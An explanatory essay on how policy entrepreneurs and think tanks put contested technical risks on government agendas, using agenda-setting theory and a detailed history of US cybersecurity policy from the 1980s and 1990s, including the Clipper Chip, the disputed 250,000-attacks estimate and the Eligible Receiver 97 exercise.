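# How think tanks and policy entrepreneurs turned contested technical risks into government priorities: cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI

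## How a technical risk gets onto a government's agenda

A policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Political scientists have spent decades asking why some problems reach it while others, perhaps just as serious, do not. Their answers often include two kinds of outsider. A policy entrepreneur is a person who invests time, money or reputation to get government to take up a problem or adopt a solution. A think tank is an organisation outside the normal chain of government that produces research and advice meant to affect policy. Many policy entrepreneurs work in think tanks.

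Since the 1980s, small groups of experts, mostly in the United States and later also in Britain, have warned governments about attacks through computer networks, the deliberate release of disease, and advanced artificial intelligence. When the warnings began, the disasters the experts feared had barely happened, if at all. Governments nevertheless came to devote presidential orders, offices and budgets to each danger.

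Officials could not check these warnings the way they check a claim about road deaths. A road safety office can predict next year's deaths fairly well from how often they happened in the past, which is called the base rate. A national blackout caused by hackers, or an epidemic of an engineered virus, had no base rate when experts first described it. The past would have been a poor guide anyway, because attackers change their methods as defences change, and AI systems change so fast that an estimate about one generation may not fit the next. Experts therefore disagree, often widely, and a quiet decade does not resolve the disagreement, since it could mean either that the danger was always remote or that the precautions worked. Here, a technical risk is contested when it has no base rate, it involves an adversary or a technology that is still changing, and experts are divided about it.

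### Kingdon's three streams

The most widely used account of agenda-setting comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who based his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon found a less orderly process than the older picture, in which officials notice a problem, experts draw up the options, and government picks the best one. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model, a 1972 theory of organisations. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) recounts that this model described organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

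In Kingdon's version, three processes, which he called streams, run at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, conditions compete for the attention of officials, who learn of them through indicators (statistics that show a change), feedback on existing programmes, and sudden events. In the policy stream, specialists in universities, agencies, congressional offices and think tanks circulate proposals and revise them, sometimes for years. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

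The streams occasionally meet when a disaster or a new president makes officials want to act on something. Major change is then possible for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur still has to show officials that an existing proposal addresses the problem that now worries them, and that they have a political reason to adopt it.

Timing matters a great deal in this account. Attention moves on quickly, so a group that starts designing its solution when the window opens is already late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that many windows open and most close before anyone has used them. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, advises having the solution ready before the attention arrives. This is practical for a think tank that worries about an event nobody has yet seen, because it can draft the directive, estimate the cost of the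 office, get to know the staff who will matter, and wait.

Advocates can also attach the same solution to different problems, which is one reason framing matters. Framing means presenting an issue as a particular kind of problem, so that certain remedies and agencies seem natural. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), an early attempt to apply Kingdon's work to AI risk, uses the example of disabled people's access to transport. A city that treats access as a transport problem can buy special vans, but one that treats it as a civil rights problem has to rebuild its buses and subways. A break-in to a government computer can likewise be framed as a crime for the police, an act of war for the military, or a case of bad software, which directs attention to the companies that sold it.

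Kingdon's account ends when an issue reaches the agenda, but many proposals fail after that. Signé describes several attempts to extend the model. The simplest, by Nicole Herweg and colleagues in 2015, has two windows. The first produces a worked-out proposal, and in the second the government decides whether to adopt it. Vetoes and party numbers matter little in the first window but can block adoption in the second. Livia Johannesson and Martin Qvist found that entrepreneurs got a reform through this stage by excluding opponents, drawing attention away from the controversial parts, and moving in small steps so that decision-makers committed themselves before they could see its full extent. These methods can win a decision, though they presumably also leave some people feeling that they weren't consulted.

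The model's terms are loose, which matters for everything built on it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they take seriously the complaint that researchers define its terms differently. After any success, a historian can find a problem, a proposal, a willing politician and something that looks like a window. Cairney and Zahariadis have tried to make the model testable by attaching measurable signs to each stream, such as a sudden change in an indicator or the strength of organised opposition. Most case histories, including most accounts of cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI policy, do not meet that standard, so the model is best treated as a list of things to look for.

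### What a disaster does and does not do

A risk without a base rate has almost no indicators, so its advocates depend more than others on events. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an event that draws officials and the public to a problem, and he thought some disasters could push everything else aside. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* and came to a more cautious view. He wrote of *potential* focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or reveal the possibility of harm to a definable place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. It is hard to know in advance whether such an event will change anything.

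*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence and concludes that many disasters raise attention briefly but never open a policy window. A single event tends to have less effect than an accumulation of events. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings in the United States have repeatedly drawn attention but seldom changed the law, partly because the opposing sides promote competing accounts of the problem. Birkland also found, in work that Signé summarises, that it matters whether organised groups are ready to mobilise over the issue. So although advocates need an event, it may pass without consequence if no advocates take it up.

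Birkland's definition includes events that reveal only the possibility of harm. A minor intrusion or a short outbreak can count if people see it as a sample of something worse, and advocates can partly shape whether they do. Epidemics fit the definition less well because they usually build up over weeks or months. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues tested whether COVID-19 fit by counting mentions of five diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020 and comparing the counts with case numbers. The pandemic had a profound effect on both agendas, but it did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, and by early 2021 it had produced little learning that would help with the next hazard. They also warn against treating a new law as proof that a government has learned anything. Many laws passed after a disaster do little more than give existing institutions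 extra money.

### Experts and the language of security

Officials who are uncertain about a problem look for advisers, and some advisers come as a group. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) describes one such group, the epistemic community, as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and policy aims. When officials do not understand a problem well enough to know where their own interests lie, the network can tell them, and its influence can last if members take posts in ministries and agencies. On the ozone layer, for example, scientists helped to frame the question for governments and to identify specific policies.

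Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, connect this idea to Kingdon's model by placing epistemic communities in the problem stream, while other groups develop the policy tools and fight the political battles. The idea fits contested risks imperfectly. Haas had in mind a demand for descriptions of physical and social processes, and he explicitly excluded guesses about other people's intentions and about the probability of discrete events. A president consulting an expert on bioterrorism wants those guesses, because the questions are whether someone will attempt an attack and how likely it is. Divided experts also lack shared standards of evidence. G. John Ikenberry's study of economists and the post-war settlement, one of those Haas introduced, found that experts could reach agreement only in areas removed from political conflict. A group of experts with a strong common view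 may therefore be an epistemic community in Haas's sense, or it may be one side of an argument that has better access to government than the other.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known with their colleagues as the Copenhagen School, studied what happens when someone calls a problem a matter of security. Their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) sets out the theory of securitization, in which a leader or agency presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued and claims the right to take exceptional measures against it. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. The issue then leaves normal politics, where bargaining is slow and costs are openly debated. Philosophers call such a claim a speech act, because saying it performs an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* repeats the book's comparisons with betting,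 making a promise and naming a ship.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors in which the book traced the process: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. In each, an "existential" threat is a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, such as a state or a way of life. "Existential risk", a common phrase in debates about AI, refers more narrowly to the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

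Securitization theory shows what advocates gain and lose by presenting a problem as a security threat, without settling whether the threat is real. They gain speed, money and the interest of powerful departments. They lose some control, because the defence and intelligence agencies that take over the problem have their own aims, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the remedy works. Wæver was wary of treating more and more subjects as security matters, because the concept could end up covering all of politics.

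### The tools of government and four signs of priority

In the United States, a president can act alone in two main ways. An executive order is a signed and published instruction to federal agencies, based on powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given to the president. A presidential directive does similar work on national security, normally through the National Security Council staff, and may remain secret. Both are quick, and a successor can cancel either with a signature. Only Congress can provide new money, by passing an appropriation, a law that lets agencies spend a stated sum on a stated purpose, usually for one year. A statute, which is any law that Congress passes and the president signs, can place lasting duties on companies, states and individuals whom an order could reach only through an older statute. Members of an advisory commission take evidence, publish recommendations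 and disband. They have no power over anybody, but a commission can still matter a good deal in Kingdon's terms because it gives outsiders an official place to write down solutions before a policy window opens. In Britain, a prime minister whose party controls the House of Commons can set up and fund an office with much less bargaining.

Politicians can mention a risk in a speech at almost no cost. Four things are better signs that the executive has made it a priority:

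- A directive from the president or prime minister. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which told agencies to protect critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, banking, telecommunications and water whose failure would harm the whole country.
- An office with staff. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models.
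- New money. Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, came with about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other weapons.
- Duties that bind others. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, using powers from a statute of 1950.

Some of these signs are politically harder to win than others. Perry and Uuk draw on the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who argued that the type of a policy shapes the politics around it. When a government spends money on a particular project, the recipients welcome it and the costs are spread over all taxpayers. When it restricts what businesses may do, the businesses affected know exactly what they stand to lose and oppose the rules. The public rarely follows these disputes, so they tend to involve only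 regulators, experts and the industry. A campaign might therefore get a directive, an office and a budget with little trouble and meet serious resistance only when it asks for duties on businesses.

### Did the advocates cause it?

Suppose a think tank publishes a proposal in March, an attack happens in June, and the president signs an order much like the proposal in September. The think tank will probably say that it shaped the order, but the attack might have led to the same order without the proposal. Officials might have wanted the policy for years and cited the think tank because it was useful to have an outside authority. Or the think tank's staff, who talk to officials every week, might have heard what was coming and recommended it. The timing fits all of these explanations. Telling them apart would require knowing what would have happened if the advocates had stayed silent, which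 nobody can observe directly.

Claims of influence are common. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide for people who want to do this work, credits "a small group of motivated individuals" with establishing ARPA-H, a US agency for ambitious health research with a $3 billion budget, through agenda-setting papers and technical assistance. They may well have made the difference. But Congress created the agency under President Biden, who had led a federal cancer research drive as vice president and had his own reasons to want it, so the papers may have affected the agency's design or timing more than whether it was created. Advocates who need donors have a motive to overstate their influence, and opponents who want to show that a hidden lobby is running policy have a motive to overstate it too. Agreement between the two sides that a group was powerful is therefore weaker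 evidence than it seems.

To judge whether experts had influenced policy, Haas and his contributors tracked policymakers' beliefs in one country over time and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where none was. If governments without the experts adopted the same policy at about the same time, the experts probably mattered little. This method is harder to use on American security policy, because there is one federal government and other countries often copy it. Historians can still look for warnings that went nowhere, since studying only successful campaigns makes every tactic look effective.

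Within a single case, some kinds of evidence are better than others. A draft that predates the disaster shows that the event did not generate the idea, though it may have generated the will to act. Dates can rule out a claim, for example when officials had settled on a policy before the report that supposedly inspired it. Records of meetings show that a group had access to officials, not that it persuaded them. Wording that passes from an outside paper into an official text is strong evidence that somebody used the paper, but an official who already agreed with it might have copied it to save time. Testimony from officials with no stake in the group's reputation helps, particularly when they can name an option they would otherwise have chosen.

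Experiments come closest to showing whether advocacy causes legislators to respond. Researchers can send different messages to randomly chosen legislators and compare the responses, which rules out the possibility that advocates approached only people who already agreed with them. These experiments usually measure small outcomes, such as whether an office opens a message or asks for more information. To link those outcomes to a signed directive, researchers still have to rely on documents and testimony.

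## Warnings about computer attacks, 1983–1996

### A film, a directive and a law

On 8 June 1983, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, President Ronald Reagan described the plot of *WarGames*, a film he had watched four days earlier, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, to that question.

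The screenwriters had wondered whether an outsider could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at RAND, a think tank funded by the Air Force. Ware had been warning about open networks since 1967, and he told them that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends. Vessey took the president's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In Birkland's terms, the film served as a focusing event, and Ware had helped to make it believable.

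The surviving documents make the film look less decisive than it does in Kaplan's account. President Jimmy Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications, PD-24, in 1977. A CIA cover note dated 7 September 1983 is attached to a draft of its replacement, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite PD-24, which first met on 29 August, and the NSA supplied the draft. The main change was to cover computers as well as telecommunications, and the CIA official already described the NSA's proposed role as "controversial". The note does not mention the film. Reagan's question may have added computers to a revision that was due anyway, or the NSA may have wanted them there regardless. In either case, the NSA stood to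 gain from the policy and had a draft ready within three months of his question.

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), known as NSDD-145, made the NSA's director "National Manager", with authority to test government systems for weaknesses and to approve security standards for them. He could not examine another department's facilities without its head's permission, and private companies would receive encouragement, advice and sometimes help. This was narrower than Kaplan's account, which says the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all computer networks in the United States. But the directive covered "sensitive, but unclassified" government information, and it told a group of senior officials to identify sensitive information in private hands. It also gave the NSA, which had no mandate to watch Americans, a say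 over the computers of civilian departments.

At first the reaction was mild. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive was a positive step. Opposition hardened after October 1986, when John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Its definition of sensitive information covered economic, agricultural and industrial data. Officials from security agencies also visited companies that sold access to databases and asked about their foreign customers. Librarians, database companies and civil liberties groups protested, and Representative Jack Brooks of Texas held hearings. The White House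 withdrew the policy in March 1987.

Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. The act put the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency that soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge of setting security standards for unclassified federal computers, and let the NSA offer technical advice. In its testimony on the bill, *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the GAO observed that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose. Both sides agreed that the government should protect its computers, but they fought over which agency should do it.

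### Pearl Harbor, cyberwar and "The Day After"

Computer security then dropped out of high-level politics for several years, though technical experts kept raising it. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that jammed thousands of computers on the early internet. In *Computers at Risk* (1991), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, wrote that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Most of the book was less dramatic. The committee wanted a common set of security principles, a private non-profit foundation to promote them, and a repository of incident data, because nobody had reliable figures on how often break-ins happened.

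Winn Schwartau, a security consultant who also wrote thrillers, gave a more memorable warning in June 1991, when he told a House subcommittee that poorly protected government and commercial computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". The phrase presented weak passwords and unpatched software as the prelude to a surprise attack by a foreign power, and implied that officials who ignored the warning would share the blame. Contractors adopted the phrase. Elon University's collection of old predictions about the internet includes a 1995 example from Ronald Gove of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which sold security services to the government.

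In 1993, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND published "Cyberwar Is Coming!" They used "cyberwar" to mean military operations organised around information, in which one side knows far more than the other about where everyone is. One of their models was the thirteenth-century Mongol army. They used "netwar" for struggles over what a society knows or believes. Officials and journalists adopted "cyberwar" but mostly used it for computer attacks.

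Between January and June 1995, RAND also simulated computer attacks in a series of tabletop exercises, scripted simulations in which current or former officials make decisions in an imagined crisis. The Pentagon office that oversaw communications and intelligence commissioned the series. Roger Molander, who ran it, had worked on nuclear arms control at the National Security Council and had founded Ground Zero, a campaign to teach the public about nuclear war. According to the GAO's *Information Security* (1996), the players were senior members of the national security community and representatives of telecommunications and computer companies.

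Each exercise was called "The Day After". The players split into groups, read the script for each stage and had a limited time to agree on advice for their superiors. They first faced a crisis as it developed, then dealt with the aftermath of a heavy attack, and finally returned to the present to decide what the government should do now. The script put the United States and its allies in a conflict with Iran during a Persian Gulf crisis in 2000. Cash machines at two large banks in Georgia credited and debited thousands of dollars at random, and customers panicked. Hidden code in a railway computer sent a freight train into the path of a high-speed passenger train in Maryland. Telephones failed in Washington, an airliner crashed in Britain, and Cairo lost power. Computers at most military bases then came under attack, and weapons began to malfunction.

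RAND concluded from the exercises that attackers could acquire the necessary techniques fairly cheaply and that the government had no adequate way to tell an attack from an accident. An exercise can reveal the second problem, because the players had to look for a warning system and could not find one. The exercises were much weaker evidence that the attacks would work, since the scriptwriters had decided that in advance. But they gave people who would later write policy a shared memory of a disaster that had not happened, which is very useful to advocates when a risk has no base rate.

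The warnings had so far brought little money. In February 1994 the Joint Security Commission, a panel that reviewed security for the Pentagon and the CIA, recommended that the Pentagon spend at least 10 percent of its computing infrastructure budget on protecting that infrastructure. The Senate Armed Services Committee estimated this at $500 million to $1 billion a year. Route Fifty's *All talk and no action sums up DOD systems security budget* (1995) reported no sign of such urgency in the next year's budget.

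### The Clipper Chip

Government officials wanted Americans to have better protection against eavesdroppers, but the FBI and the NSA feared that strong encryption would defeat their wiretaps. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton White House announced the Clipper Chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls while still allowing police to decrypt them.

Two Clipper telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key for each call, and their chips encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, an algorithm that the NSA kept secret. Each chip also sent a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number and the call's key, which was encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. The government kept each chip's unique key in two halves, one at NIST and one at the Treasury. Police with a court order could record the call, read the serial number, collect the two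 halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

Companies and privacy groups opposed the plan together, though for different reasons. Software and hardware makers expected foreign customers to refuse products whose keys the American government held, and they already resented export rules that treated strong encryption as a weapon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought many of these firms into a working group with civil liberties organisations. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gathered tens of thousands of signatures on an electronic petition. Opponents also invoked the 1987 act, in which Congress had made NIST responsible for civilian standards. NIST was now preparing to adopt a secret NSA algorithm as a federal standard. Almost all of the roughly 320 public comments NIST received were hostile, but it adopted the standard in February 1994.

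That summer Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip verified the access field with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could feed it random blocks until one passed. There are 65,536 possible checksums, and the search took less than an hour on a related device that Blaze tested. The user could then use the NSA's encryption without giving the police access. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who wanted looser export rules, that the administration would consider other approaches for computer networks. Few people outside government bought the telephones. In 1995 and 1996 officials tried softer versions that let private firms hold the keys and offered easier exports in return, but industry resisted those too.

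The demand for police access came more from worries about wiretaps than from the warnings about computer attacks, but the fight over it damaged the credibility of the officials who had issued those warnings. The agency most qualified to describe the threat had twice backed a remedy that increased its own reach, and an organised coalition had opposed it both times.

### The 250,000 attacks

Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, avoided that quarrel by concentrating on the size of the danger. His staff had spent eight months interviewing people in industry and government, and he and two other members of Congress had asked the GAO how often hackers attacked the Pentagon. In its report of 22 May 1996, the GAO said the Pentagon may have suffered as many as 250,000 attacks in 1995.

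Nobody had counted the attacks on the Defense Department's computers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) ran the department's networks and tested their security by attacking them, usually at the invitation of a local commander. According to the GAO, DISA had launched 38,000 test attacks since 1992 and broken in 24,700 times, or 65 percent of the time. Staff at the target sites noticed 988 of these break-ins and reported 267. That is one report for every 142 test attacks, which the GAO rounded to 1 in 150. (The GAO described this as the share of successful attacks that were reported, but that share was about 1 in 93.) Defense installations had reported 559 real attacks in 1995. If they had also reported 1 in 150, the total was about 84,000.

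That is a third of the published figure. Rick Smith (1996), a security engineer, pointed out the gap on an internet mailing list within weeks but could not explain it. The most likely explanation is that DISA had used an older and smaller set of tests. Its figures from about 1995 showed 8,932 systems attacked, 7,860 penetrated, 390 intrusions noticed and 19 reported. The share penetrated matches the 88 percent success rate that DISA was still quoting just before the hearings, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Security in Cyberspace* (1996). The GAO's published summary also gives 1 in 500, while the body of its report gives 1 in 150.

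| Share of attacks assumed to be reported | Basis | Estimate from 559 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 142 | 267 reports from 38,000 tests | about 80,000 |
| 1 in 150 | GAO's rounding | about 84,000 |
| 1 in 470 | 19 reports from 8,932 tests | about 263,000 |
| 1 in 500 | GAO's summary | about 280,000 |

Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon later summarised the calculation as about 500 reports multiplied by 500, according to *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998) by George Smith, a sceptic who wrote about computer viruses. If the older tests are the source, the national estimate rested on 19 people who had reported an intrusion, and another 19 reports would have halved it.

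The method had other weaknesses. DISA had tested less than 1 percent of the department's systems, some of them several times, and had chosen them largely by invitation. The calculation also assumed that staff reported real attackers as rarely as they reported DISA's testers. Kevin Ziese, who had led the Air Force's investigation of a well-known break-in at Rome Laboratory in New York, called the figure bogus and said that it included users' mistakes and harmless queries. Another critic, Vin McLellan, in *Re: CIA Fears UmpTeen InfoNukes* (1996), suspected that the reasoning was circular and thought that the Pentagon's real trouble was badly trained administrators who did not install published fixes. The GAO's findings partly support him. It interviewed 24 people who ran systems at four bases, and 16 said that they lacked the time, experience or training to do the job properly.

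The estimate of as many as 250,000 attacks in one year lost its caveats as people repeated it. At the first hearing, on 22 May, witnesses acknowledged that it was only a guess, according to a report by the IEEE (1996), the engineers' association. An Associated Press story in the Minnesota Daily gave a figure of 162,500 successful attempts, which was the estimate multiplied by DISA's 65 percent success rate. Nunn's staff made the same calculation in their statement on 5 June, although the 65 percent was the success rate of a trained team that typically spent a week on each network. In his opening remarks that day, in *Security in Cyber Space*, Nunn (1996) spoke of as many as 250,000 attacks "every year", although the estimate covered only one year. In a September speech printed in the Congressional Record (1996), he cited the figure and warned against waiting for an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

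The general in charge of defending the Pentagon's networks still quoted the figure in early 1999, according to Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2000). By then the department had installed monitoring devices. HeraldNet's *Defense gets e-attacked* reports that they recorded 22,144 attempts in 1999, including simple scans, and that about 3 percent caused shutdowns or other damage. The count was less than a tenth of the estimate, though the comparison is rough because monitors miss some intrusions. The estimate was wrong, or at least unsupported, but officials also believed that hackers working for foreign governments had copied large amounts of unclassified data in a few cases.

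Nunn's staff had a better-founded but less noticed complaint that no intelligence agency could show them a national assessment of the threat. One agency sent ten people to brief them, then admitted that only one person worked on the subject full time. Companies would not help either. SAIC withdrew two witnesses just before the 5 June hearing because its clients did not want their weaknesses discussed in public, even in general terms. The staff recommended a national policy, compulsory reporting of intrusions into government systems, and a threat centre that would combine the police, the intelligence agencies and the military.

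Nunn acknowledged in June that a working group under Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general, was already studying the problem, so he cannot take all the credit for what followed. On 15 July 1996, the day before the last hearing, Clinton signed an order creating a presidential commission to examine threats to critical infrastructure.

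## The first presidential directive on cyber threats, 1995–2003

### From a truck bomb to a commission

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh parked a truck full of fertiliser and fuel outside a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. No computer played any part in the attack. Three years later, the policy process it started produced the first presidential directive on protecting power, banking and telephones from hackers. (Reagan's 1984 directive had dealt with the security of government information.)

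Clinton first responded with a directive on terrorism that required the Justice Department to review the vulnerability of government buildings and assemble a cabinet-level group on infrastructure. Jamie Gorelick led this group, which Nunn acknowledged in June 1996. She told Federal Times in 2016 that most people had expected it to concentrate on physical security. But experts from the military and the NSA told the group that anyone could find information on the internet about how to disable the systems that control pipelines and transport. "This was terrifying to us," Gorelick recalled, and she wrote to the cabinet that the group was broadening its scope.

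In Kingdon's terms, the bombing opened a policy window for action on terrorism, and agencies already worried about computer attacks used it. Gorelick was recalling events twenty years later and had played a leading part in them, so her account may make the turn to computers seem more orderly than it was. The dates support her account, though, since the group's authority came from the response to the bombing.

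The group recommended a presidential commission that would bring cabinet agencies and private companies to a common view. Little happened until Senator Nunn arranged hearings in 1996. Gorelick then suggested to White House officials that they might be wise to act before she had to testify, and Clinton signed Executive Order 13010 on 15 July.

The White House's *Executive Order 13010* named eight kinds of critical infrastructure and distinguished physical threats from "cyber" threats, meaning attacks on the information or communications systems that control the infrastructure. It gave the commission a year to complete its work, later extended to fifteen months. In the meantime, the FBI was to chair a task force with full-time members from the Pentagon and the NSA. The police and security agencies therefore had an organisation in place before the commission had advised whether one was needed.

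### What the commission found

Clinton chose Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general, to chair the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection. Ten agencies could each nominate two members, one of whom could come from outside government. The Department of Commerce (1997) described this as ten federal members and ten outsiders, but the order allowed an even split without requiring one. The commission's report, *Critical Foundations* (1997), lists 20 commissioners with their employers. Besides Marsh, thirteen worked for federal bodies, including two each from the NSA and the FBI and one from the CIA. The other six came from AT&T, IBM, Georgetown University, the railway companies' association, the association of state utility regulators and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. No commissioner came from a think tank or a civil liberties group, but the commission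 did use outside work. It cited the National Research Council's book *Computers at Risk* and complained that progress on the book's principles had lagged.

Marsh told the president in October 1997 that the commission had found no evidence of an impending cyber attack that could cripple the country's infrastructure. The commission also conceded in its report that physical attack was probably still the most worrying threat, but it concentrated on cyber threats because they were new and poorly understood.

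The commission argued for acting anyway because of what attackers could do. Power, telephone and transport companies increasingly ran their systems through shared networks, so a small failure might spread from one industry to another. An attacker needed only a computer, a modem, a telephone line and software that anyone could download. Because these all have ordinary uses, an intelligence agency could not watch for them as it watched for missile silos. The commission therefore proposed focusing more on the capacity for harm and less on who might intend it.

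This reasoning made the threat look very large. One table in the report put the number of people with the skills for a cyber attack at 17 million in 1996, up from thousands fifteen years earlier. It also listed 1.1 million software specialists who could disrupt the public telephone network. These are roughly counts of people who worked with computers, whether or not they had any intention of attacking. The actual incidents the commission described were much smaller. Attackers had blocked emergency telephone lines in some communities, and one had caused a large outage on a fibre-optic telephone loop. Insiders had done most of the known damage.

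Its main recommendations were:

- a policy office in the White House
- a council of chief executives, cabinet secretaries and state and local officials
- a clearing house in each industry through which companies could share information about attacks
- a national warning centre
- more education and research.

Marsh asked for $500 million for security research in the following year, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *US government calls for cyberterrorism plan in wake of study*. The commission "consciously avoided proposing significant changes in regulation" and relied on voluntary cooperation because, it said, owners understood their systems and already had a strong economic interest in protecting them. This also avoided a conflict with the industries whose employees had helped to write the report.

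### An exercise and three teenagers

The commission got its most vivid evidence from Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran from 9 to 13 June 1997, while the commission was still working. A team of about 35 people, led by the NSA, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba who wanted to force the United States to change its policies. Military commands and civilian agencies had to respond.

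The exercise had two computer phases, which provide very different kinds of evidence. In the first, according to the Pentagon briefing slides *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, the attacks on power and emergency telephone systems were simulated. Controllers told the players that electricity had failed in places from Detroit to Oahu. The planners based these failures on weaknesses they had assessed, but did not turn anything off to demonstrate them.

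In the second phase the team broke into real military computers. It had spent three months probing several hundred unclassified networks, using hacker techniques available on the internet and, according to the commission, no inside information. It entered many of them and gained administrator access to some. The targets included the National Military Command Center and Pacific Command. The team changed and removed data, interrupted e-mail and disrupted telephones. The defenders could barely detect the attacks, and nobody had the job of coordinating the Pentagon's response. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle 2018) uses newly declassified records to describe a third phase, with a mock ship hijacking and mock hostage-taking at satellite tracking stations. Keith Abernethy, who chose the attackers' targets, said they did only about 30 percent of what they could have done.

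The commission reported that the simulated attacks on companies and the real break-ins would together have disrupted some military bases. It concluded that the exercise was a glimpse of future war and did not overstate the danger. The break-ins support the narrower claim that the Pentagon's unclassified networks were badly defended. The claim that hackers could have cut the power rested on assessments that the public could not see. In July 1998 John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, said that officials had not let the team take down the power system, "but we made them prove that they knew how to do it".

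George Smith, the sceptic who had attacked the estimate of 250,000 intrusions, replied in Issues in Science and Technology that the Pentagon would not show anyone the proof. In one part of the script, an e-mail falsely announced that the 911 emergency service had failed, and so many people dialled 911 that it did fail. Smith ridiculed this, writing that television would have reported a real failure first and that many internet users would have recognised a hoax.

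Eight months after the exercise, real intruders broke into Pentagon computers. Between 1 and 26 February 1998 they probed servers for a known flaw in the Solaris operating system, got in through it, planted a program that gathered data, and returned later to collect it. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Gulf because Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors. Some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), which published the FBI's memos, investigators asked whether Iraq was behind the attack.

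The investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, traced the break-ins to two 16-year-old boys in Cloverdale, California, and searched their homes on 26 February. In March Israeli police detained the boys' mentor, a slightly older teenager named Ehud Tenenbaum. A patch for the flaw had been available for months (The Register, 2000). The boys had entered computers that handled logistics and accounts but had damaged no systems or data. Estimates of the scale differ greatly. An FBI memo of 25 February listed at least 11 compromised Pentagon systems, while *The Cyberwar Debate* (Bendrath, 2001) gives more than 500 break-ins across a much wider range of government and private networks.

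Hamre had called the intrusions "the most organized and systematic attack" the Pentagon had seen. An article reposted by Information Security News complained that he kept saying so after the culprits were known, even though an official film about the case described it as "purely recreation". The officers who prepared the Pentagon slides asked what determined and sophisticated attackers could do if teenagers could do this.

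This argument has some force, because a system that teenagers can break into will not stop a capable enemy. But it also meant that the case would count as a warning whoever was responsible. If the hackers had been Iraqi, they would have proved that the enemy had arrived, and as bored teenagers they proved how easy an attack would be for one. Their age did not show whether a capable enemy wanted to attack. Since they had used an unpatched flaw, patching systems was a cheaper remedy than creating a new command.

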